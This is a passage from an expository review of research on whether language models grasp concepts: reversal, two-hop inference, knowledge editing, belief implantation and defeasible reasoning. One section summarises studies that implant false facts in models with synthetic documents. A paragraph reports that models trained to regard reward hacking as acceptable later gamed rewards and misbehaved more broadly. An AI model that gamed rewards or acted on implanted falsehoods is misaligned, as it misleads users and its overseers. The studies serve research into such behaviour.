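More consistent models repeated more mistakes, but a given model didn't repeat more mistakes about the concepts it used more consistently. When the researchers gave each model its own constant, the coefficient for consistency fell from 1.116 to 0.147, which they couldn't distinguish from zero (p = 0.66). If consistency itself caused the mistakes, we would expect to see the effect within models too. Some other difference between models may explain both the consistency and the repeated mistakes, but it is hard to identify with ten models at most.

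Much of the link comes from one check, in which a model must give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then say whether the reasoning is incomplete. Without this check, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for similarities within each model as well as within each concept. Perhaps a very thorough model explains itself fully even when asked not to, correctly judges its reasoning to be complete, and so counts as inconsistent. Such a model would probably also leave out fewer safety warnings, and missing warnings are common among the mistakes on the doctors' list.

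The result within models matters more for testing a model's grasp of particular concepts. It provides no evidence that a model is more reliable about the concepts it uses consistently. But the data are limited because 63% of the pairs are based on the equivalent of two mistakes or fewer, so the analysis could have missed a modest link in either direction.

### One rule, ten grids

A model that works out a rule from examples can't be reciting a definition. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested models this way in *ConceptARC at Scale*, using puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows three grids before and after a change, such as recolouring every object inside a box. The model has to work out the rule and apply it to ten new grids. The researchers made 100 puzzles for each of 16 concepts, including "inside and outside", "count" and "same and different". They checked every puzzle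 by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 63% of the grids correctly. It did best at finding centres (83%) and worst at counting (33%). It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its errors had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. So it seems to have grasped some rules well and others only partly, and a single test grid per puzzle could not have shown which rules it had grasped well.

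Some of the model's failures may have been slips, because one wrong cell makes a whole grid wrong. Faulty puzzles are a less likely explanation, because the puzzles were checked by hand and, for 69% of them, each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model.

The researchers also trained a much smaller model on the puzzles alone. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles, and with 24 examples, it did so in 58%. Three examples had been enough for the human reviewers to see a single rule, but that may be because other rules that fit the examples never occurred to them, a weakness that keystones share.

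Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations also group the puzzles more by the operation they require, such as recolouring or moving, than by the 16 concepts the puzzles' designers had in mind. Mondorf and colleagues haven't shown that the model uses this grouping to solve the puzzles, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a model sorts cases under the same concepts as the people testing it.

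Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with publicly downloadable weights so that others could repeat their work. The 2025 experiment on definitions used models that are now several generations old, and the newest models Mancoridis and Hitzig tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of these studies included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so they don't show how often the strongest current models misapply a concept they can define. The nearest evidence is from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessors of two of these models, which still accepted flawed solutions to problems they could solve. But that test measured how well they grade mathematics, not how well they apply a definition.

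## Do models draw the consequences of what they have learned?

Some consequences follow only from two facts together. If Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a town called Showing, then Russ's spouse was born in Showing. A language model may find both facts in its prompt, the text it is responding to, or it may have learned them in training, which adjusts the billions of numbers (weights) that determine its output. Models are much better at combining facts in the prompt than facts learned in training, so the same model can look competent or incompetent at an inference depending on where it got the premises.

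### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". For example, a model trained on a sentence describing Daphne Barrington, an invented celebrity, as the director of "A Journey Through Time" could say what she directed, but not who directed "A Journey Through Time".

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found strong evidence that the model does understand "director". They first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity sentences, meaning they trained the finished model further on them. It then almost never picked the right name out of four, which is worse than guessing, because it always preferred names that it had learned to produce as answers. When the researchers put all the sentences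 in the prompt instead, the same model got nearly every question right.

The prompt helped less with other material. One set of documents described 110 categories of animals and objects in made-up words, so that dogs were "gruds", mammals were "abmes" and warm-blooded things were "rony". A reader told that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony can infer that gruds are rony. The model made such inferences better when the documents were in its prompt than when it had been fine-tuned on them. But if the documents gave only one fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to, the model did poorly either way.

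Changing the training can help models with reversals. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues had the model work out reversals and other consequences of sentences in its prompt, then fine-tuned it on what it had written. This worked about as well as putting the sentences in the prompt.

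A repaired model may produce a correct reversed answer from a second memory instead of inferring it from the original fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied a repair that hides parts of a sentence and trains the model to fill them in. On the celebrity sentences, this raised accuracy on reversals from near zero to 86% for one model and 45% for another. But when the researchers never hid the celebrity's name, accuracy fell to 0%, so the models could recover only what they had practised predicting. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than some pairs of different facts. The researchers conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries.

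### Joining two facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of facts like the ones about Russ and Hay. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on many paraphrases of each fact, with the two facts of a pair in separate documents. For 450 pairs, they also trained the models on the combined question, to teach them how to join facts. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

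The models learned the individual facts. They did well on questions that combined these facts when they could write out the steps, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Writing the first step helps because it puts Hay's name into the text the model is responding to, so the model only has to recall where Hay was born.

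One of the four models, Llama 3 8B, could sometimes answer immediately when both facts had been in the same training document or were in the prompt. It also had some success when only the first fact was invented. For example, the researchers taught it that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. It got about 20% of such questions right, but it knew only about 65% of the real-world facts they required, such as who created Scala.

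Questions about real people are harder to interpret, because a model can guess the answer without combining facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might say the United States just because her name and that country often appear together. They therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

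Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Without written steps, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of them and 34% of the three-step questions. Greenblatt had added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which add no information but give the model more computation before it answers. Without the added numbers, Gemini's two-step score was 46%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly, and there is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

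Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, provide the most direct comparison of how well models combine facts from the prompt and facts from memory. They asked questions such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" and counted only those for which a model knew each fact separately. For the prompt version, they used invented names throughout and added 16 similar chains of facts as decoys. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined two facts from the prompt correctly every time, but two facts from memory only 37% to 64% of the time. When the questions required four facts from memory, no model answered more than 12% correctly.

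These results, all without written steps, suggest that the source of each fact matters a great deal:

| First fact | Second fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | In the prompt | 100% (DeepSeek, Kimi, Nemotron) |
| From original training | From original training | 37–64% (the same models) |
| From fine-tuning | From original training | About 20% (Llama 3 8B) |
| From fine-tuning | From fine-tuning, in another document | Chance (four models, including GPT-4o) |

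The rows also differ in their questions and models, so the exact gaps between them mean little. Having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough either. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of connections among 50 to 60 randomly labelled points. The same three kinds of model could almost always name a point connected to a given one, but named a point exactly two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time. In networks this sparse, a random guess would be right roughly one time in seven. Here the model has to search the list and exclude direct neighbours, whereas the wording of a question about the director of *Jaws* makes clear which fact to look up next.

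Smaller models do poorly even on easy questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of different designs on up to a trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Only the largest models, with 8 billion weights, reached about 50% on a simple two-step question about birth years. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

### Editing a fact

Joining facts also matters for correcting a model. If a model learns that a woman has become a citizen of Japan, its answer about her head of state should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called such changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They found that the main editing methods of the time often changed the targeted fact without changing others that depended on it.

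Newer tests can hide this failure. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) points out that some two-step questions have the edited fact as their last step, so the right answer is the very word the model has just learned to say. An example is "What country is the author of this book a citizen of?" after an edit to the author's citizenship. Simple fine-tuning gets 81% to 89% of these questions right, but only about 30% of those where the edited fact comes first, as with the head of state. Questions that end with the edited fact made up 241 of the 300 in one of Shi's test sets.

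### Why the second step fails

The fine-tuned models in Shi's experiments could state the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, and they had already learned 86% to 91% of the second facts. So either they couldn't draw the inference, or they could but didn't have the new fact in a usable form.

To find out which, Shi compared the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces for each piece of text. Shi compared the hidden state for a phrase like "the country she is a citizen of" with those for "Japan", the new country, and for the old one. Near the end of the layers that the second step draws on, the phrase's hidden state was closer to the new country's than to the old one's in 23% of cases before the edit, and in only 38% after fine-tuning. The model mostly still represented her old country when it read the phrase, even though it had learned to say "Japan".

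Shi then replaced only the phrase's hidden state with the one for the new country. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised one model's accuracy from 21–28% (depending on how the fact had been trained in) to about 55%. Inserting an unrelated or outdated country didn't have this effect. This is very good evidence that the model could already draw the inference and lacked only a usable premise. Shi also developed a method that trains models directly to produce the right hidden state. The resulting models answered 62% to 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% for the original models with their original facts.

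A model can also be unable to use the second fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on artificial facts and on some questions that combined them. The model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had been the second step of a training question, but it always failed if it had learned that fact only on its own.

Their explanation is that recalling a single fact takes only the lower layers, and the upper layers just turn the result into a word. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the first answer and the upper layers have to look up the second, which they haven't learned to do for facts that were trained on their own. Running the text through the same layers twice solved the problem, because the lower layers, where the facts were stored, could then look up the second answer too. This might also explain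 why Balesni and colleagues had some success with facts about real things like Scala, since those facts could have appeared in many kinds of sentence during the original training.

A model trained on combined facts doesn't necessarily learn to combine others. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the training text also combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of a person's friend. At best, a model correctly answered 78% of new two-step questions about these people. No model correctly answered more than 2% of such questions about people who appeared only in single facts, even when it recalled 97% of those facts. The models failed at three-step questions about both groups. The researchers conclude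 that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

A correct answer to a two-step question is hard to interpret without knowing what the model was trained on. A wrong answer is just as ambiguous, because the model may have learned the inference and both facts but be unable to combine them in one pass through its layers.

### How deeply models hold implanted facts

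Someone who believed that cakes bake best at 450°F would set the oven to that temperature and defend the choice if a friend objected. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use and defend implanted false facts in this way, rather than only repeating them. They implanted 24 such facts, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were invented events, and others ranged from subtle technical errors to absurdities such as gravity obeying an inverse cube law.

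The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact. They stated it in a persuasive prompt, altered selected weights directly, or fine-tuned the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted. They then asked three questions about each model:

- **Does it use the fact in distant tasks?** For the cake fact, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
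- **Does it keep the fact under challenge?** They told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against it over four turns.
- **Does it represent the fact as true?** They trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones by the model's hidden states, and applied it to the implanted fact.

Altering selected weights worked badly throughout. Models given a persuasive prompt used the fact in distant tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged. Training on documents did well on all three tests for most facts, and letting a model think for longer made almost no difference. The training worked less well for absurd facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

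The ordinary probe classified most of the trained-in facts as true. For a stricter test, the researchers trained 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model, then trained new probes to tell them apart. These probes identified most of the false facts but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. A difference that a probe detects might reflect the style of the artificial documents rather than disbelief.

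The variety of the documents mattered most for distant tasks. With the total held at 40,000 documents, models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as those trained on many kinds of document, but used the fact much less in tasks that didn't mention it. This fits the work on two-step questions, where a fact learned in one form often helped only with questions of that form. However, the documents were based on detailed accounts of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its implications, so a model may have read some of the consequences it later seemed to draw.

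Facts in the prompt show the opposite pattern. Models readily reason from them but give them up easily. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to change this by training Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact stated at the top of each document. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. But when challenged, the model still gave up a fact more easily than models trained on documents about that fact alone.

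The model often followed the stated fact but said where it came from, as a careful person might when reading from a note, so the original 9% is no sign of poor understanding. People can also work out what follows from a claim they think is false, such as that a clay vase is made of rubber. Believing a claim is therefore different from understanding it, and only distant tasks provide much evidence about whether a model does both.

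A model may endorse a claim without that claim affecting what it learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that described reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success in a task, as acceptable behaviour. The models then endorsed it. But when they later learned to reward hack, their behaviour also became worse in many unrelated ways, as if they had learned that they were bad. Telling the models in the prompt during this second stage that reward hacking was acceptable prevented this wider change. Jose and Stastny found that documents can predictably shape later learning by adding new associations, but do not easily override old ones.

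### Negation and entailment

Some consequences follow from a single fact. For example, someone who thinks a vase is probably fragile should also think it probably isn't sturdy. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) measures this kind of consistency by treating the probabilities a model gives as prices for bets.

Suppose that a model gives "The vase is fragile" a probability of 0.7 and "The vase is not fragile" a probability of 0.5. A full bet on a claim pays 1 if the claim is true. A trader sells the model half a bet on each, collecting 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. Exactly one of the claims is true, so the trader pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.10 whatever the vase is like. In general:

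guaranteed profit = |P(claim) + P(negation) − 1| / 2

For entailment, the doubt about a conclusion may not exceed the combined doubt about its premises:

1 − P(conclusion) ≤ the sum of 1 − P(premise) over all the premises

A model that is 80% sure a ball is scarlet should be at least 80% sure that it is red. But if a conclusion depends on ten premises and the model is 95% sure of each, it only has to be 50% sure of the conclusion. So someone who accepts every step of a long argument but hesitates to accept its conclusion may be reasoning well.

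Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Their probabilities were nearly consistent within one question format, but asking about negations or changing the format let someone betting against the models make a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15. For a claim and its negation, that would mean probabilities adding up to 1.3 or 0.7. This inconsistency may come partly from learning to predict text by people who disagree. If those who accept a claim tend to write formally and those who reject it tend to write casually, a model that predicts both groups perfectly will give the claim different probabilities depending on how formally the question is phrased, and training on more text of the same kind wouldn't change this.

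Training against such bets cut the profit to be made from inconsistent probabilities for a claim and its negation about a hundredfold, but half the runs ended with useless probabilities. A model that gives every claim a probability of one half is perfectly consistent about negation, yet its probabilities don't distinguish true claims from false ones. Adding a reward for accuracy fixed this, although the largest model was consistent partly because it gave most items probabilities near 0 or 1. This consistency seems necessary for a good grasp of "not", but far from sufficient.

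### How much failure does understanding allow?

Nobody is consistent about everything. Thirty independent claims can be true or false in more than a billion combinations, and Dragonevskiy notes that no known practical method can check a large set of probabilities for complete consistency in the general case. So we can't expect complete consistency from people or machines, but this doesn't settle how much inconsistency is too much.

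The philosopher David Lewis recalled in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982) that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. On Brandom's account, he was committed to a contradiction whether he noticed it or not. Yet Lewis clearly understood "parallel". He drew on different beliefs on different occasions, and he could see the problem once he considered all three together.

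The same treatment seems fair for models. If a model fails to join two facts from memory but joins them when both are in the prompt, or when it can write out the first step, its failure is weak evidence that it doesn't understand "spouse" or "born". Similar reasoning applies to the reversal curse. Anyone who understands "mother" can infer "Tom is Mary's child" from "Mary is Tom's mother", and models can do this when the sentence is in the prompt. Human recall also depends on direction, which is why reciting the alphabet backwards is hard. It would be much stronger evidence of misunderstanding if a model regularly read that a ball was scarlet and then denied that it was red, since no missing fact could explain that.

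But this excuse has limits. A pupil who saw that the teacup would break only when someone reminded her that it was china and that the saucepan was heavy would go on breaking teacups, because in ordinary life nobody tells her which facts to combine. A model that writes out its reasoning can often supply the missing premise itself, at least when the question makes clear which premise it needs. A request for oven code doesn't mention the unusual fact the model has learned about cakes, so using that fact in the code is better evidence of understanding than answering a question that spells out both steps.

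## Do models withdraw a claim when told of a defeater?

Someone who expects a struck match to light should stop expecting it on learning that the room has no oxygen. A model can err by keeping a claim it should withdraw or by withdrawing one it should keep. Researchers have tested language models for both errors since 2020. The early tests used everyday sentences, for which people had to judge the right answers. Later tests used invented words and symbols, for which a program can work out the answers.

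### The first tests

In 2020 Rachel Rudinger and colleagues published a collection of everyday inferences, each paired with a further piece of evidence. A model has to classify the evidence as strengthening or weakening the inference. This tests whether the model recognizes a defeater, but not whether it would withdraw a claim in response to one.

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) uses a set of questions called Belief-R to test whether models withdraw a claim. One question starts with the premises that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she does have one. It then adds one of two further premises. The first is that she will study late there if the library stays open, which makes most people unsure whether she will, because the library might close. The second is that she will study late there if she has textbooks to read,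 which only gives her another reason to go.

The researchers tested about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo. They averaged each model's accuracy on questions where the conclusion should become uncertain and on questions where it should stand. The best average was about 50%. A model that never withdrew a conclusion would also score 50%, because it would get all of the second group right and none of the first. Models that were better at withdrawing conclusions were usually worse at keeping those that should stand.

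The answer key is open to doubt, though. The models had to say what "necessarily had to follow" from the premises, and by strict logic it still follows that the woman will study late. The premise about the library staying open only raises the possibility that it will close. Wilie and colleagues had five people judge each question and kept those on which at least four agreed, so the key reflects how people ordinarily understand such sentences. A model that kept the conclusion may have taken the question literally.

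Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 patterns of inference involving generics. Generics are sentences like "Birds fly" that stay true despite exceptions. In one pattern, a model reads that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety doesn't fly, and has to say whether one can infer that Tweety flies. The models got 87% of these questions right on average, which is less impressive given that the last premise flatly contradicts the conclusion.

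The models did much worse at saying whether a conclusion follows deductively, with no room for exceptions. "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" don't deductively entail that Chuck is cute, but only 25% of answers to questions of this form were right. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that the models either can't tell the two kinds of inference apart or read "Cats are cute" as "All cats are cute". Some may also just tend to say yes. Writing out their reasoning didn't help, and it lowered the better models' scores by 11 percentage points on average, partly because they began to treat exceptions as counterexamples to the generic.

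Also in 2025, Emily Allaway and Kathleen McKeown published DEFREASING, which tests how models infer the properties of a kind's members from the properties of the kind. Kirkpatrick and Sterken note that it covered 12 models and five rules. All these tests are fixed lists of questions, so later models may have been trained on them. A model can also answer questions about Tweety correctly from stored facts about penguins, without any reasoning.

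### Kitylus and titanium

To avoid both problems, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (*DERELAB*, 2026) built a program that writes new conversations about things with invented names, such as "kitylu" and "deraw". Each conversation opens with some general rules and facts, then asks whether a claim about one of these things is true. It then adds facts one at a time and repeats the question after each one. The model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" each time.

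A second program derives the correct answers using the specificity principle. A fact about the thing itself overrides any general rule, and the program returns "unknown" if two rules conflict and neither is more specific.

The following conversation is in the same style as the real ones but shorter. It starts with the rules that tools are generally made of titanium and that titanium things are generally silver. The kitylu and the deraw are both tools, and Expert A is more reliable than Expert B.

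| New fact | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Is the kitylu silver? | Yes |
| The kitylu is heavy | Is the kitylu silver? | Yes |
| The kitylu is not made of titanium | Is the kitylu silver? | No |
| None yet | Is the deraw silver? | Yes |
| Expert B: the deraw is an exception to the rule that tools are made of titanium | Is the deraw silver? | No |
| Expert A: tools are generally silver | Is the deraw silver? | Yes |

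The kitylu's weight has nothing to do with its colour, so the answer stays the same. The next fact breaks the chain of inference from "tool" to "silver". Expert B breaks the same chain for the deraw, but Expert A then reinstates the claim by giving a reason that doesn't depend on titanium.

The researchers call this default reasoning. In these conversations, the model also has to say after each new fact whether the fact strengthened the claim, weakened it or had no effect. Other conversations test inheritance reasoning, in which things belong to a hierarchy of kinds and inherit each kind's properties unless a fact blocks them.

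Sadhu and colleagues put 18,390 questions from 900 conversations to nine models. They ran one of these, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning ("thinking") both on and off. GPT-5-mini also reasoned before answering, but GPT-5.1 did not. The table covers moments in default reasoning when a model had just answered "yes" and then received a fact that either supported or defeated the claim:

| Model | Correct after a supporting fact | Correct after a defeating fact | Labelled the defeating fact as weakening |
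|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.6% | 30.7% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 88.1% | 87.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 97.0% |

The researchers define the bias gap as the first column of figures minus the second. It is 0.94 for GPT-5.1. For Qwen3-32B, turning thinking on reduces the gap from 0.67 to 0.01, but the model also makes more mistakes after supporting facts. Almost every model has a gap, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for one's beliefs and resist evidence against them.

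The gap alone does not support that interpretation. A model could have the largest possible gap without favouring any evidence if it ignored every new fact and repeated its last answer, or if it followed the evidence but never said "no".

### "No" or "unknown"?

Sadhu and colleagues count "no" as the correct revision when a fact breaks the chain, so they score both "yes" and "unknown" as wrong. A model that answers "yes" has kept a claim that has lost its support, while one that answers "unknown" has withdrawn the claim and arguably should go no further. Losing the reason to think the kitylu is silver gives no reason to think it is some other colour, as with Pollock's undercutting defeaters.

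In their instructions for default reasoning, the researchers ask whether the information supports the hypothesis, but they don't explain how "no" differs from "unknown". Someone who takes "no" to mean "the information doesn't support the hypothesis" will answer as the researchers intended, while someone who takes it to mean "the kitylu isn't silver" will prefer "unknown".

The researchers write that several models continued to answer "yes" after correctly labelling a fact as weakening, but they don't publish a full breakdown of the wrong answers. Another of their figures suggests that GPT-5-mini rarely kept answering "yes". In stretches of conversation where the correct answer at the end differed from the one at the start, it ended by wrongly repeating its first answer only 2% of the time. If it rarely stuck to its first answer and rarely changed to "no", its usual response to a defeating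 fact was probably "unknown".

The inheritance conversations support the same conclusion. In these, the model is told to answer "no" if a fact blocks the property for the thing in question, and "unknown" if it can't tell. GPT-5-mini revised correctly 99.7% of the time. Clearer instructions may not fully explain this, since inheritance conversations are also simpler, but a model that was generally unable to withdraw claims couldn't have done it.

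Sadhu and colleagues describe GPT-5-mini as recognizing that a fact weakens the claim but failing to act on it. If its wrong answers were mostly "unknown", that description is unfair, because changing from "yes" to "unknown" is a reasonable response. The description may better fit GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B without thinking, which wrongly ended with their first answer 43% and 48% of the time. The two Llama models answered "unknown" so often that the researchers call it evasion.

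The labels depend on the order of the questions. Models normally labelled a fact just after answering the main question. When the researchers reversed the order for six models, Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled only 26% of defeating facts as weakening, down from 97%, and the figure for Qwen3-32B without thinking fell from 80% to 41%. The models may therefore have chosen many of their original labels to fit the answer they had just given. GPT-5-mini wasn't among the six, so we don't know how much its 95% depends on the order.

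Reversing the order increased the bias gap for five of the six models and hardly changed it for Gemma-4-31B. Another Gemma model had seemed to have no gap, but its gap was 0.26 with the order reversed.

### Facts that should change nothing

In some inheritance conversations, the hierarchy has several branches, and a new fact may be irrelevant because it concerns a kind on a different branch from the thing in question. In the easier conversations, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer to a wrong one after 36% of these irrelevant facts, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so less than 1% of the time. GPT-5.1 did not achieve this low rate simply by never changing its answers, since it revised correctly after 71% of defeating facts in inheritance reasoning.

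The researchers also tested how models label another negative fact when a claim has already lost its support. They count this fact as having no effect, but Llama-3.1-70B labelled it as weakening 84% of the time, which they attribute to the negative wording. But the label is easier to defend than they allow, because a second break in a chain makes the claim harder to restore, and someone might reasonably call that weakening.

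### Finding where an argument fails

Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, replaced words with symbols altogether. One of their rules makes "ko9" a reason to accept "ls2". In six of the test's twelve tasks, a model analyses a set of arguments, for instance by identifying which claims stand. In the other six, it has to add rules, premises or preferences that make a claim stand or fall. A program checks the answers, and one mistake usually makes a whole answer wrong.

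Of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, solving 82.4% of 1,440 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.9% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 45.0%.

In the task closest to withdrawing a claim, a model is given a set of arguments and a change to that set, and must identify which claims gain or lose their standing as a result. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 87% of these problems, while Qwen3.5-27B solved only 15% and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B solved 5%. The problems also include claims that the change doesn't affect, so a model can't succeed by withdrawing every claim.

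Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst at diagnosing defeat, solving 57.5% of the problems. In these problems, a model has to find every point where the support for a claim fails. In one problem, a premise conflicts with a stronger premise, an exception blocks a rule, and a stronger argument contradicts an intermediate conclusion. For two of these points, the model also has to explain why an attack on the defeater fails.

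Gemini 3.8 Flash's 57.5% on the diagnosis problems is an average of 100% under the last-link principle and 15% under the weakest-link principle. These are two ways of deciding which of two conflicting arguments is stronger. The last-link principle generally compares only the last uncertain step of each argument, while the weakest-link principle can also take earlier steps and premises into account. Suppose a detective makes a very good inference from the word of an unreliable witness. The witness's unreliability can count against the argument under the weakest-link principle, but it needn't under the last-link principle.

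So the model can find defeaters and explain why they work, but it often makes mistakes with one stipulated way of comparing arguments. The weakest-link principle isn't harder for every model, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 73% of the diagnosis problems under it and 28% under the other principle. The two sets of problems also contain different arguments, so it is hard to say exactly what caused either difference.

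### Practice with symbols

Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding it for correct answers to new problems of the same kinds. They then tested it on unseen problems and on the older tests:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen ArgGYM problems | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Rudinger and colleagues' inferences | 82.4% | 84.4% |
| DEFREASING | 70.0% | 70.2% |
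| Belief-R | 49.9% | 49.6% |

Most of the improvement on ArgGYM came from tasks in which the model adds something to change the outcome. Success on these rose from 24% to 80%, while success on the analysis tasks rose only from 16% to 27%. So the model improved mainly at finding a change that works, and less at working out which claims stand. The small gain on the 2020 inferences came partly from the model giving readable answers more often.

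On Belief-R, the model almost never revised a conclusion when the answer key required it, either before or after training, which is why its score was so close to 50%. But the model may have interpreted the questions literally, in which case more practice in logic would probably not change its answers. The result is therefore weak evidence that practice with formal defeaters doesn't help a model recognize defeaters in everyday situations. The model's scores on DEFREASING are better evidence of this, though they come from one model and one training run.

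### Giving up too much

Neither DeReLab nor ArgGYM included any Claude model, any version of GPT-6 or Gemini 4. A newer study from November 2026 tested ten open-weight models and none of the leading ones, but it found a different kind of mistake.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told models to choose whichever candidate has priority, or the highest scorer if none does. For example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. All the models chose B. The researchers then withdrew the statement that B has priority and asked again. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score.

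The models chose correctly only 46.7% of the time in cases like this. They were right 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score, so that the answer should change. Writing a brief reason first raised the 46.7% to 74.5%, but in some of these reasons the model still made the same mistake of excluding the candidate that had lost priority and comparing only the other two.

This confuses losing a reason to choose B with gaining a reason not to choose B, like concluding that a wall isn't red because a red light is shining on it. The models also had more trouble keeping answers than changing them on two sets of logic problems, but not on a set of simple stories. Telling them to reconsider the remaining evidence helped only a little. Training on such problems helped much more, but mainly with problems of the same kind.

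The models in Sadhu and colleagues' experiment often seemed to keep claims too long, while those in Park and colleagues' gave them up too readily. Both studies tested Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The wording may also contribute. "Withdraw 'B has priority'" names B and sounds like a correction, which could suggest that B was the wrong answer. "The kitylu is not made of titanium" mentions neither the claim about the kitylu's colour nor any mistake. Models that respond to such cues instead of working out what support remains will appear to make opposite errors in the two experiments.

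### When nobody states the rule

A model can answer every question about the kitylu without knowing anything about titanium, because it is given rules for what leads to what, and each defeating fact mentions something in those rules. With a real match, nobody provides a list of rules that includes oxygen, so a person has to know that burning needs oxygen and notice that this matters. Tests with invented words therefore show whether a model can handle defeaters once it has the relevant rules, but not whether it knows what would defeat a claim about real things.

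Using real words isn't enough to test this knowledge. Kirkpatrick and Sterken compared questions about real kinds with matching ones about invented kinds, such as zarpies that live in the ocean. Models' answers to the two versions had a correlation of 0.95. This is good evidence that the models were following the form of the inferences, but it also means their knowledge of real kinds made little difference.

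In a similar test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced their invented names with real ones, such as "mandolin", but still stated the rules in the conversations. The change made little consistent difference in default reasoning. In hierarchies with several branches, all seven models improved, by 2 to 24 percentage points, perhaps because familiar names are easier to keep apart.

Medicine provides a better test, because doctors have to judge for themselves what a new finding means. In a script concordance test, someone considers a possible diagnosis, learns a new fact and says how much more or less likely it makes the diagnosis. The score depends on how closely the answers match those of an expert panel. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that even reasoning models score substantially lower on these tests than on ordinary multiple-choice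 medical exams, and are systematically overconfident. So a model can know a lot of medicine and still misjudge how a new fact affects a diagnosis.

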